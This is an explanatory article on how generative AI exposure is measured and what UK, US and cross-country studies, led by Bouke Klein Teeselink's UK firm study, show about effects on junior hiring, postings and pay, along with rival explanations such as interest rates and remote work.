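# Bouke Klein Teeselink's UK study and the wider evidence on AI and employment

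## How exposure to AI is measured and used in forecasts

Bouke Klein Teeselink, a lecturer in economics at King's College London, studies how generative AI affects employment. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text or code on request. In 2025 he reported that hiring had fallen in the UK firms and occupations more exposed to the technology since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, mainly for junior positions. Economists still disagree about whether AI caused that decline and how far such results can support forecasts of the jobs AI will remove or create.

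In this research, exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could speed up substantially. A job can have a high score even if nobody in it uses AI (economists call actual use "adoption"), and a highly exposed occupation can gain or lose jobs.

### From tasks to firms

Klein Teeselink took his scores from an earlier project. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, started from O\*NET, a US database that splits 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. They asked whether a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a person needs for a task without lowering the quality of the result. Raters chose among three labels:

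- E0, no exposure: the model saves little or no time, or the work gets worse.
- E1, direct exposure: the model on its own, used through a chat window, at least halves the time.
- E2, exposure with extra software: the model alone falls short, but a tool that developers could build on top of it would at least halve the time.

The authors call the 50 percent threshold somewhat arbitrary. They chose it partly because raters could apply it easily and partly because they guessed that savings in real workplaces would be lower than their estimates.

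The authors labelled the activities that clearly need physical work, and annotators who had already reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, labelled the rest. Separately, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled every task using slightly reworded instructions.

The labels yield three summary scores for each occupation. Alpha (α) counts only E1 tasks. Beta (β), the main score, adds E2 tasks at half weight, and zeta (ζ) adds them at full weight. On β, about 80 percent of US workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent are in occupations with at least half exposed. The choice of score changes the results greatly. By the human ratings, 3 percent of workers have over half their tasks exposed if only the model itself counts, and up to 49 percent do if software that developers might build around it also counts.

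The example below is an imaginary online merchant with five tasks. O\*NET classes tasks as core or supplemental, and Eloundou and colleagues give core tasks double weight. Only the first task comes from O\*NET; the other four and all the labels are invented.

| Task | Weight | Label | β value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail customers to confirm orders and shipment | 2 (core) | E1 | 1 | 2 |
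| Predict which goods to restock | 2 (core) | E2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Pack parcels | 2 (core) | E0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write product descriptions | 1 (supplemental) | E1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inspect returned goods | 1 (supplemental) | E0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 8 and the last column to 4, so the merchant's β is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. The same labels give an α of 0.375 and a ζ of 0.625.

Klein Teeselink calculates a firm's exposure by averaging the occupational scores of everyone who works there, as he explained to Singh (2026) in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*. Suppose a shop employs four merchants who score 0.5 each and six packers who score 0.05 each. Its exposure is (4 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.05) ÷ 10 = 0.23. A rival with eight merchants and two packers scores 0.41, so it counts as more exposed even if none of its workers has ever used a chatbot.

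### Comparing firms before and after ChatGPT

Economists then compare how employment changes over time in more and less exposed firms, usually with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that between 2022 and 2025 employment rises from 1,000 to 1,020 in highly exposed firms and from 1,000 to 1,050 in less exposed firms. The exposed firms grew by 2 percent and the comparison group by 5 percent, so the estimate is 2 − 5 = −3 percentage points. The exposed firms have 20 more workers than before, but 30 fewer than if they had kept pace with the comparison group. A relative decline like this is easy to misread as a count of lost jobs.

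The −3 measures the effect of AI only if the two groups would have kept moving together had generative AI not arrived, which economists call the parallel-trends assumption. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without AI, but they can check whether the groups moved together beforehand. Klein Teeselink told Singh that his did, in employment, new openings and salaries. This gives the assumption some support, but anything else that began to affect exposed work in late 2022 would still look like an effect of AI.

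Remote work is one possible confounder, since the jobs that people can do from home are often the ones a language model can help with. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) used their own exposure index to track online vacancies in Britain. New postings shifted away from more exposed occupations after 2022. But the shift had started before ChatGPT, and the negative association disappeared once they let occupations suited to remote work follow a separate path over time. This does not refute Klein Teeselink, who used different data and compared firms as well as occupations, but it makes the parallel-trends assumption harder to accept without further evidence.

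A relative decline does not translate directly into a national total of jobs lost. If some of the people exposed firms did not hire found work in the comparison group instead, the gap between the groups would overstate job losses across the economy.

### From exposure to forecasts

Forecasters have to combine exposure scores with assumptions about how quickly firms will adopt AI and what they will do with the time it saves. Most of the disagreement between forecasts comes from those assumptions.

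The best-known cautious forecast is by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relied on a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the productivity gain to the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks that AI affects times the average cost saving in those tasks. His calculation for the next ten years runs as follows:

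1. Weighted by their economic value, 19.9 percent of tasks are exposed, going by the scores of Eloundou and colleagues.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those exposed tasks within the decade. That leaves 0.199 × 0.23, or 4.6 percent of all tasks.
3. AI saves 27 percent of labour costs in those tasks. Labour makes up about 53.5 percent of their total cost, so the overall saving is 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4 percent.
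4. The gain is therefore 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66 percent.

The 0.66 percent figure is the rise in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) over the full ten years, or less than 0.07 percent a year. Acemoglu suspects that even this is too high, because the early experiments used to estimate the cost savings tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

The 23 percent seems to be the least reliable input. It comes from research on computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a custom system, whereas a chatbot subscription is cheap. The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling this one doubles the result to about 1.3 percent. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), by economists at the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Wharton Budget Model, keeps Acemoglu's framework but covers a wider range of occupations and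 bases the pace of adoption on the spread of the commercial web and cloud computing.

Acemoglu's formula estimates AI's effect on productivity but not on employment. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* (2024) also estimates job losses, for the UK. Researchers at the institute, a British think tank, had a version of GPT-4 estimate how much time AI could save on each O\*NET task, and concluded that full adoption would save 23.8 percent of private-sector working time. They then assumed that firms would turn a quarter of that saving into job cuts. With nearly 25 million private-sector workers, that comes to about 6 percent of jobs, or about 1.5 million. The one-quarter figure is more an analogy than a measurement, because it is based on other studies of AI and on how firms have cut staff in past recessions.

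The institute spread these losses over several decades in four scenarios and regards "tailwind" as the most likely.

| Scenario | Jobs displaced in total | Years until new tasks appear | Peak rise in unemployment | GDP gain by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailwind | 1.5 million | 5 | 340,000 (2040) | 11% |
| Jet stream | 1.5 million | 3 | 290,000 (2035) | 14% |
| Whirlwind | 3 million | 10 | 1.5 million (about 2040) | 14% |
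| Breeze | 800,000 | 10 | 400,000 (late 2040s) | 5% |

AI is equally capable in the "jet stream" and "whirlwind" scenarios, and firms adopt it at the same speed. But peak unemployment is five times as high in "whirlwind", because firms cut twice as many jobs and new kinds of work take ten years to appear instead of three. Even so, AI causes 274,000 redundancies in the worst year of "whirlwind", fewer than the 450,000 a year that the UK averaged from all causes over the preceding decade. The researchers excluded AI as generally capable as a person because they thought it was probably decades away, an exclusion that is now harder to justify.

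Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects much more abrupt change. In a May interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. He gave no calculation like those Acemoglu and the institute published. He argued that models were improving fast and that firms, which then used AI mostly to help their staff, would shift to having it do the work instead in "as little as a couple of years or less". He repeated the warning in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that by July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, was arguing that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. That is evidence against the early end of Amodei's range, which runs to May 2030.

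Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a large survey of academic economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports that the median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. They nonetheless expected US growth of only 2.5 percent a year, compared with 2.0 percent in a typical official or private forecast, and a small fall in labour force participation, about as large as demographic change would cause anyway. The economists gave a 14 percent chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, and the experts expected substantially larger effects if that happened.

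Joseph Briggs, an economist at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, has a higher figure for jobs, projecting that AI could displace one in 11 US workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Briggs also found that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns. If he is right, steady unemployment during an expansion is weak evidence that AI isn't affecting jobs, and hiring is a better place to look for early effects.

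### Why the same exposure can add or remove jobs

Klein Teeselink gave Singh the example of a freelance researcher who sells ten units of research a year at $10,000 each, earning $100,000. AI then halves the time each unit takes, and researchers undercut one another until the price also halves, to $5,000. Whether the field now needs more or fewer researchers depends on the elasticity of demand, which is how strongly the quantity bought responds to a change in price.

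Suppose that clients respond to the lower price by buying 25 units instead of 10. Each unit takes half the old time, so 25 units require as much work as 12.5 did before. The field needs 25 percent more labour, and revenue rises to $125,000. If clients buy only 15 units, which require as much work as 7.5 did before, the field needs 25 percent less labour and revenue falls to $75,000. At 20 units, the need for labour doesn't change. A profession of 100 researchers would grow to 125 in the first case and shrink to 75 in the second, even though its exposure score is the same in both.

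If the elasticity is a constant ε, halving the price multiplies the quantity sold by 2^ε and the labour required by 2^ε ÷ 2, so employment grows when ε is above 1. The two cases above have elasticities of about 1.3 and 0.6.

Klein Teeselink uses car manufacturing as a historical example of elastic demand. Assembly lines made workers far more productive, cars became affordable, and the industry employed more people as a result. He concedes that economists know little about which occupations would follow this pattern today. The researcher example also assumes that competition passes the whole saving on to clients. If the price did not fall, clients would have no reason to buy more, and half the labour would be surplus.

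Employment also depends on more than demand for the same product. In their review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) add that consumers may spend what they save in other sectors, and that new technology can create new occupations. The effect of AI also depends on which tasks it takes over. Klein Teeselink and his co-author Dan Carey argue that when AI does the difficult parts of a job, more people can do what remains and pay should fall. When it does the easy parts, the job demands more expertise and pay should rise. They report early evidence of this difference in salaries among jobs with the same number of exposed tasks.

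### Limits of the scores

The Eloundou labels date from 2023. Raters had in mind the models then available through ChatGPT, which did not yet include GPT-4, and they had to imagine most of the software that would qualify a task for the E2 label. Some of that software is now in routine use. Klein Teeselink told Singh in May 2026 that he no longer writes code and only checks what AI tools write for him.

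Raters also disagree, with GPT-4 and the human raters matching on 65.6 percent of labels under the β scoring. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators knew language models better than they knew many of the occupations, and barbers oddly received fairly high exposure scores.

Estimates of exposure still vary widely between models, even as the models have improved. Henseke and colleagues put the same questions about British jobs to nine models released over several years. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent with one model to 38 percent with another. The models agreed much more on which jobs were more exposed than others, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92 (1 would be an identical order). The disagreement is therefore a bigger problem for forecasts than for difference-in-differences studies, because Acemoglu's formula depends on the level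 of exposure, while a comparison of more and less exposed firms depends mostly on the order. Differences in the order can still affect a study's results, though. In the British vacancy data, after the adjustment for remote work, seven of the nine models gave a significant positive link between exposure and postings and two gave a small negative one.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) later built a different kind of index in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*. It is based on reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by letting it attempt a task many times and rewarding success. They had a language model remove the O\*NET tasks that need a physical body (43.9 percent) and score the rest on eight features, such as whether a computer can check the result and whether developers can simulate the setting cheaply. Data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks score highest.

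Across all tasks, the new index and the GPT-4 version of β have a correlation of 0.912, much of it because both give physical work low scores. Among the tasks that pass the physical screen, the correlation drops to 0.379, and the correlation with the human-rated β is slightly negative. Power plant operators and railroad conductors score low on β and high on the new index, since they can tell at once from instruments whether they have done the job correctly. Chief executives and musicians score high on β and low on the new index, because success in their work is hard to define.

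Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink stress that their index does not predict net employment either, partly because cheaper output may raise demand. Its pattern by seniority still fits poorly with the expectation that the recent fall in junior hiring will simply continue. Exposure averages 37.0 out of 100 in entry-level positions, peaks at 42.9 in mid-level ones and is lowest, at 34.2, among executives.

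## The UK study of exposed firms and occupations

*Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Klein Teeselink, 2025) follows UK firms and occupations from 2021 to 2025, starting less than two years before ChatGPT's release. Klein Teeselink used millions of job postings and LinkedIn profiles, according to Vickers in *Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'?*. The profiles record where people work and in what position, and the postings list employers' vacancies.

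He compared more exposed firms with less exposed ones, and separately did the same for occupations. The firm comparison shows whether employers with many exposed staff shrink or stop recruiting, but it can miss a firm that replaces exposed jobs with other jobs and stays the same size. The occupation comparison captures that shift but can't show what happened to the employers. He told Singh that in both comparisons the more and less exposed groups diverged only gradually after ChatGPT's release. That makes sense if firms take time to respond to a new technology, but it also makes the turning point hard to date, and a lot else was changing in the UK economy at the time.

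### Fewer junior staff and fewer vacancies

The first three results below are the study's headline figures. The other four come from a weaker secondary source, *UK's 8 Million AI-Exposed Jobs* by Can Robots Take My Job. Klein Teeselink's comments to Singh agree with the direction of those four results, but he didn't say how large the effects were.

| Outcome | Change relative to the less exposed group | Reported by |
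|---|---|---|
| Total employment in highly exposed firms | −4.5% | Vickers |
| Junior positions in those firms | −5.8% | Vickers |
| Chance that such a firm posts a vacancy | −16.3 percentage points | Vickers |
| Employment in high-paying firms | −9.6% | Can Robots Take My Job |
| Employment in low-paying firms | about 0 | Can Robots Take My Job |
| Job postings for exposed roles | −23.4% | Can Robots Take My Job |
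| Advertised pay for exposed roles | −6.3% (£2,951) | Can Robots Take My Job |

The 16.3-point drop is in the probability that a firm advertises any jobs at all, regardless of how many people it wants. If 60 percent of highly exposed firms would otherwise have advertised, 43.7 percent now do, a drop of more than a quarter. It's no surprise that this figure is much larger than the fall in employment, since a firm that stops recruiting keeps most of its existing staff for years.

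The two employment figures don't quite fit Vickers's report that the decline fell almost entirely on junior positions. If no other jobs disappeared, a 5.8 percent fall in junior positions would produce a 4.5 percent fall overall only where juniors make up about 78 percent of staff (4.5 ÷ 5.8). Averages across firms of different sizes don't have to add up exactly, but either the study's junior category is very broad or some senior employment fell too.

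Klein Teeselink told Singh that in high-wage industries and occupations, the more exposed groups clearly fell behind the less exposed ones after ChatGPT's release, while in low-wage industries and occupations the two groups kept moving together. Job postings fell most for technical roles such as software engineers and data analysts, and rose slightly for customer-facing roles such as sales representatives.

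The paper suggests that language models may narrow wage inequality, because the losses fell on well-paid work. But Klein Teeselink is "very worried" about inequality in general. He expects AI to raise the returns to owning capital and thinks high earners are getting the most out of the tools. Pay could converge between occupations while the gap widens between owners of capital and workers, or between heavy and light users of AI in the same job.

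### How average pay can rise while advertised pay falls

Average pay at highly exposed firms reportedly rose by more than £1,300, while advertised pay for exposed roles fell. A change in the mix of staff can produce both results.

An imaginary firm has 60 senior employees on £55,000 and 40 juniors on £28,000, so its average salary is £44,200. It lets its junior ranks shrink to 30 by not replacing everyone who leaves, and it offers the five juniors it does hire only £26,000. The average salary rises to about £45,900 because juniors are now a smaller share of the staff, even though advertised junior pay has fallen by £2,000 and nobody has had a raise.

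The mix of adverts can also change. If high-paying firms cut their advertising most, the average advertised salary falls even if every remaining vacancy pays the same as before. The 6.3 percent fall therefore measures cheaper labour only to the extent that the comparison holds the type of job and employer constant.

### Replacement or uncertainty

Klein Teeselink does not think the UK study decisively shows that AI replaces workers or that it makes them more productive. Taken at face value, the results might suggest replacement, he told Singh, but "this could all just reflect uncertainty." Firms that don't know whether they will need people in a few years may be putting off hiring now, before AI has taken over any of the work.

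For example, suppose a graduate costs a firm £20,000 more than she produces in her first year, then produces £15,000 more than she costs in each of the next three. If the firm is sure it will need her, hiring her is worth £25,000. If it sees a 60 percent chance that AI will be doing her work after the first year, the expected value is 0.4 × £45,000 − £20,000, or −£2,000, and the firm doesn't hire her. An experienced worker who covers her cost from the first month is a much safer choice, so this uncertainty would reduce junior hiring the most.

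Some evidence supports this reading. Anghel reported in *AI already showing signs of slashing job openings in the UK* that a McKinsey adviser described firms pausing recruitment in anticipation of AI gains that are still uncertain. AI use was also limited in the first year after ChatGPT. In survey data that Henseke and colleagues analysed, 18 percent of British workers reported using AI-powered software at work in late 2023, and 25 percent in the first half of 2024. In the most exposed fifth of jobs, the share rose from 31 percent to 47 percent. If hiring had slowed mainly because AI was already doing the work, AI use would probably have been wider than this, at least early in the period.

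Firms that were only waiting to see what AI can do could start hiring again once they know, but firms that have handed the work to AI have little reason to.

Klein Teeselink's worry about training applies either way. Junior employees traditionally do tedious work for modest pay and gain expertise along the way. Working well with AI usually takes expertise in the field, for instance to judge whether its code is correct. If AI does the early tasks, he told Singh, the supply of future experts "dries up", and he sees no clear solution yet. A firm that only postpones hiring adds to the shortage too, because the people it didn't recruit in 2024 won't be experienced staff in 2030. Individual firms have little incentive to fix this, since each can hope to hire people others have trained.

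### Other explanations for the UK slowdown

Job vacancies across the UK economy fell 43 percent between spring 2022 and spring 2025, from 1.3 million to 0.7 million, according to McKinsey's *Not yet productive, already disruptive*. It attributes much of the wider slowdown in hiring to higher interest rates, rising employee costs, cautious households and geopolitical uncertainty. These pressures distort Klein Teeselink's comparison only if they affected exposed firms more than others.

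Rising interest rates could have produced a pattern much like the one Klein Teeselink found, including the concentration in high-paying firms and the sharp fall in demand for software engineers. The Bank of England raised its main rate from 0.1 percent in December 2021 to 5.25 percent in August 2023, and ChatGPT was released midway through that period. Software and finance have many exposed jobs and pay well, and technology firms especially had relied on cheap funding to grow. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) has also pointed to offshoring and to the drop in recruitment after the pandemic.

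The fall in junior positions does not rule these explanations out, because almost any hiring slowdown reduces junior staff first. For example, a firm with 100 junior employees might lose 20 each year to departures and promotions, and normally hire 20 replacements. If it cuts hiring by 30 percent for any reason, it ends the year with 94 juniors, 6 percent fewer, while promotions keep its senior positions filled.

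The rise in employer national insurance, a payroll tax, is a weaker rival explanation. Since April 2025 employers have paid 15 percent of each worker's earnings above £5,000, up from 13.8 percent above £9,100. Leaving aside reliefs for small employers, that adds about £806 to the cost of a worker on £25,000, or 3.2 percent of her salary, but only 2.0 percent for a worker on £60,000. The tax rise gave firms a reason to hire fewer low-paid juniors, and The Times (2025) reported that it had this effect, together with a higher minimum wage and a forthcoming employment rights bill. But Anghel noted that the burden falls mostly on sectors such as retail and hospitality, whereas Klein Teeselink found his effects in high-wage work. The increase also came more than two years after ChatGPT's release, so it may have distorted the last months of his data but can't have started the divergence.

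Junior hiring has also weakened outside the UK. The junior share of new hires is 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia, according to British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story*. Higher interest rates and the spread of remote work affected all four countries, so they could explain this shared decline, while a British tax cannot.

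Klein Teeselink's study relies partly on LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves. Office workers are more likely to have one than warehouse staff, so the near-zero effect in low-paying firms may partly reflect thin coverage. New recruits may also take months to update their profiles, which would make recent hiring look weaker than it was. That biases the comparison only if the delay differs between exposed and less exposed firms and changes over time. Job postings don't depend on workers' updates and moved in the same direction, so gaps in the profiles are unlikely to account for the whole result.

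Koopman (2026) reported in *'AI is not killing all these jobs'* that LinkedIn's UK head doubts AI is the main cause of the country's hiring decline. Hiring fell faster in London than in any other major UK city. London has a lot of professional work, so we would expect this whether the cause was AI, remote work or a slump in finance.

### Job adverts since 2017

Bank Underground's *Generative AI* (January 2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, presented Klein Teeselink's results and an early estimate by Henseke and co-authors as evidence of the same pattern. The estimate was that by mid-2025, job postings in exposed UK occupations were 5.5 percent lower than if earlier trends had continued. IFOW cautioned that the estimate did not account for the changes to national insurance. Henseke and co-authors have since revised their analysis, and the latest version supports Klein Teeselink's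 results much less.

They used official counts of online adverts by occupation, local area and quarter. Their model compares more and less exposed occupations within the same broad occupational group and removes changes common to a region. For two occupations half the exposure ranking apart, new postings for the more exposed one were about 14 percent lower, relative to the other, between early 2023 and mid-2025 than in the quarter before ChatGPT's release. On its own, this result is much like Klein Teeselink's.

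Earlier data complicate this, because job postings for more exposed occupations had already fallen a lot relative to less exposed ones during the pandemic. In 2017–19, relative postings for the more exposed occupations were roughly 27 to 36 percent higher than just before ChatGPT's release. By the third quarter of 2020, that difference had disappeared.

This matters for Klein Teeselink's check for parallel trends. His data begin in 2021, after the gap in the official counts had closed. Two groups could easily look parallel from 2021 to late 2022 without having been parallel over a longer period. A longer history would make the check far more convincing.

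Remote work is even harder to separate from AI. Across occupations, the exposure ranking has a correlation of 0.82 with the share of full-time staff who mainly worked from home in 2021–22. When Henseke and colleagues grouped the quarters into broader periods, the relative fall in new postings after 2022 was about 13 percent. Adjusting for remote work changed the estimate to a rise of about 10 percent, which was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

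That is not evidence that AI increased hiring, because the British vacancy data can't separate the effect of AI from that of remote work. The two measures are so closely related that few occupations score high on one and low on the other, and small changes in the exposure scores can change the estimate substantially. The adjustment could also hide a real effect if AI reduced hiring mainly in desk jobs that people can do from home.

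Remote work could have hurt juniors in particular. Lambert and Schindler argue that it disrupted how firms organise work and broke the lower rungs of the career ladder. A plausible reason is that new recruits learn a lot by sitting near experienced colleagues. *Canaries in the column?*, an August 2026 post on the Bank of England's blog, Bank Underground, summarises their argument and judges the evidence that AI caused the hiring slowdown to be considerably weaker than the headlines suggest.

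The pattern for pay is slightly different. Using a labour force survey with nearly 280,000 employees, Henseke and colleagues found that the pay advantage of more exposed occupations had been shrinking since 2017 before holding steady through 2023. For two occupations half the exposure ranking apart, the more exposed one's relative pay was 1.7 percent below its 2022 level in 2024, nearly 4 percent below in 2025 and over 4 percent below in early 2026. This timing fits the gradual spread of AI better than it fits ChatGPT's release date, but Henseke and colleagues do not attribute the decline to AI because the trend was already under way in 2017.

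### Postings in 39 countries

In a 2026 paper that Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite as *AI, automation, and expertise*, Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey extended the comparison to hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries. Postings for occupations with many exposed tasks, such as basic administration and data entry, fell by an average of 6.1 percent after ChatGPT's release, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). This is much smaller than the 23.4 percent fall attributed to the UK study, but the countries and occupations differ, so the gap doesn't show that Britain fared worse.

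The paper's main contribution concerns which of a job's tasks AI can do. Suppose a job consists of five equally long tasks requiring expertise levels 1 to 5, an average of 3. If AI takes over the two easiest tasks, the average rises to 4 and fewer people can do the remaining work. If it takes over the two hardest, the average drops to 2 and many more people qualify. Exposure is 40 percent in both cases, but pay should rise in the first and fall in the second.

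Carey and Klein Teeselink's example of the first case is a human resources specialist who hands the paperwork to AI and concentrates on difficult employee relations. Junior software engineers are an example of the second, because AI can do some of the specialised work that used to justify their salaries.

The finding that salaries follow this pattern is better evidence that AI matters than the overall fall in postings is. Interest rates or remote work could easily depress hiring in exposed occupations as a whole. To explain the salary finding, they would also have to affect jobs with the same number of exposed tasks differently depending on how hard those tasks are, which is possible but would require a more complicated explanation.

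Job postings fell more in countries with stricter employment protection. Carey and Klein Teeselink think this is probably because firms that are unsure what AI will soon be able to do avoid hiring people they may struggle to dismiss. The finding fits this explanation, but countries with strict protection also differ in many other ways, including how fast their economies grew after 2022.

Countries with stronger digital infrastructure had smaller declines. The researchers take this as a sign that being ready to adopt technology may limit displacement. It also counts slightly against the remote-work explanation, because good infrastructure makes remote work easier and so might have led to larger declines. However, richer countries tend to have better infrastructure, and their labour markets may have held up for unrelated reasons.

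Klein Teeselink recommends retraining workers if AI can do their most expert tasks, with an emphasis on judgment, creativity and dealing with people. He would encourage firms to adopt AI where it takes over the simpler tasks. Neither the UK study nor the 39-country paper has data on which employers have adopted it. He later studied firms that had, and found that employment grew through senior hires while juniors lost out. King's College London summarises that study in *AI adoption linked to increase in employment globally*.

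## US payrolls and freelance platforms

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), the best-known American study, used records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million US workers. Klein Teeselink told Singh that the study is "analytically very similar" to his own. The three Stanford economists have updated the paper several times.

Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021. They divide these workers into six age groups, the youngest being 22 to 25, and sort occupations into fifths by exposure, using the GPT-4 version of β. Payroll records show who holds a job more accurately than LinkedIn profiles do. But the sample over-represents large firms, and about 30 percent of workers have no recorded job title.

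### What the 13, 16 and 19 percent figures measure

In the August 2026 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026 in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, while it grew about 10 percent in the other three-fifths. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. About half of that gap comes from the decline in the exposed occupations and the other half from the growth in the less exposed ones.

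Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample, so there is no sign of mass displacement.

The earlier headline figures came from a different calculation.

| Version | Data run to | Headline | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Most exposed fifth against least exposed fifth, with controls for shocks to each firm |
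| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | The same |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Most exposed two-fifths against the other three-fifths, no controls |

On the newest measure, the shortfall grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent eleven months later. The 13 percent figure comes from an older measure and is not directly comparable with the 19 percent.

The controls deal with the possibility that exposed young people happen to work at firms that ran into trouble. In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues modelled the number of young workers in each exposure group, at each firm, in each month:

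log(expected employment) = α(firm, group) + β(firm, month) + γ(group, month)

α captures the firm's usual mix of staff, β accounts for anything that affects the whole firm that month, such as a hiring freeze, and γ is the estimate of interest. (This β is unrelated to the exposure score.) Suppose a firm has 100 young workers in the most exposed fifth and 100 in the least exposed, and a year later has 80 and 90. The model attributes the 10 percent fall common to both groups to the firm. The most exposed group's decline relative to the least exposed is 1 − 80/90, or 11 percent.

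This test is more demanding, and its result has weakened. The economists have since improved the matching of occupations to exposure scores and used workers' own job histories to fill in missing occupations. Applying the August 2025 sample rules to the current data gives a decline of about 5 percent in the most exposed fifth, which is not statistically significant, and about 12 percent in the second most exposed fifth, which is. Looser sample rules give declines of about 7 and 11 percent, both significant. I would expect an effect of AI to be largest where exposure is highest, but these results don't show that pattern. The new headline figure is simpler, but it no longer controls for problems at particular firms.

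Controlling for education also changes the estimate substantially. Without controls, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 18 percentage points less than in the least exposed. Once the economists account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halves to 9 points and is barely significant. Which figure is better depends on why employment grew more slowly in occupations with more graduates. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that degrees teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, but if the market for graduates weakened for some other reason, the unadjusted figure wrongly attributes that weakness to AI.

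The gap is also much larger among ADP's clients than in the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points, and possibly zero, in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources give similar figures, 23 and 21 points. The finding therefore looks fairly solid for office work but doubtful for the country overall.

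### Hiring, and the kind of AI use

The rate at which young people in exposed occupations leave or lose their jobs has fallen since 2022, at least as much as in the least exposed occupations. But firms are hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations, which matches the UK finding that exposed firms advertise fewer jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index to separate uses of AI that automate work from uses that assist workers. The index classifies conversations with Anthropic's AI model, Claude. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands Claude a task to complete, and as assistance if the user wants to learn something, check work or refine a draft.

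One regression included automating use, assisting use and total use of AI. Where automating use was one standard deviation higher, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. The difference was about 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and smaller still for older workers. Assisting use had no clear link with young people's employment, but was associated with growth about 2 points faster among workers aged 41 to 49.

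This pattern is some of the better evidence for AI's involvement, because higher interest rates would not obviously produce it. But it describes occupations rather than employers, so it doesn't show whether the firms that cut hiring were the ones using AI. Offshoring could also contribute, since work that people readily hand to a chatbot may also be easy for firms to send abroad.

### Agreement with the UK on jobs, disagreement on pay

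The American 19 percent and the UK's 5.8 percent fall in junior positions come from similar study designs but cover different groups. The American figure covers young people in exposed occupations, while the UK figure covers all junior positions in exposed firms, including those that AI barely affects. The UK figure should therefore be smaller even if AI had the same effect in both countries.

The studies agree less on which jobs suffered. Klein Teeselink found the damage in high-wage work and almost none in low-wage work. Among US occupations where over 70 percent of workers have degrees, employment declined more generally, so the gap between more and less exposed occupations is smaller. The gap is clearer among occupations where fewer than 30 percent have degrees. Pay and degrees differ, but they overlap enough that I would have expected a clearer gap in the occupations with more graduates.

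The two studies have conflicting findings on pay. The UK study reportedly found a 6.3 percent fall in advertised pay for exposed roles, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries by exposure. Because a change in the mix of staff could hide a fall in pay, they also looked at new hires alone and found no obvious relationship between exposure and young workers' starting pay. Their data leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

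Other American data are consistent with the UK findings. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compares occupations at the 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure in knowledge-intensive industries. In official statistics, the median hourly wage in the more exposed occupation fell 4.9 percent relative to the less exposed one by 2025, with no detectable change in employment. In data from the workforce-analytics company Revelio, advertised pay fell 8.7 percent by 2026 and starting pay fell 10.8 percent. Pay fell most in junior positions, including for workers over 40 who held them.

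The two American results on employment are easier to reconcile than those on pay. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. Even if they were a full tenth of the workforce, a 19 percent shortfall among them would lower total employment by only about 2 percent, which official statistics that combine all ages could easily fail to show.

The gap in starting pay is harder to explain. Azar and colleagues compare occupations within the same firm and account for remote work, whereas the payroll comparison is a simple average. But ADP records what firms pay, while Revelio estimates starting salaries partly from job titles, locations and other characteristics. I would not dismiss the UK pay result because of the payroll data, since advertised pay also fell and doesn't depend on Revelio's estimates. However, some firms may pay more than they advertise.

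### Whether the decline began before ChatGPT

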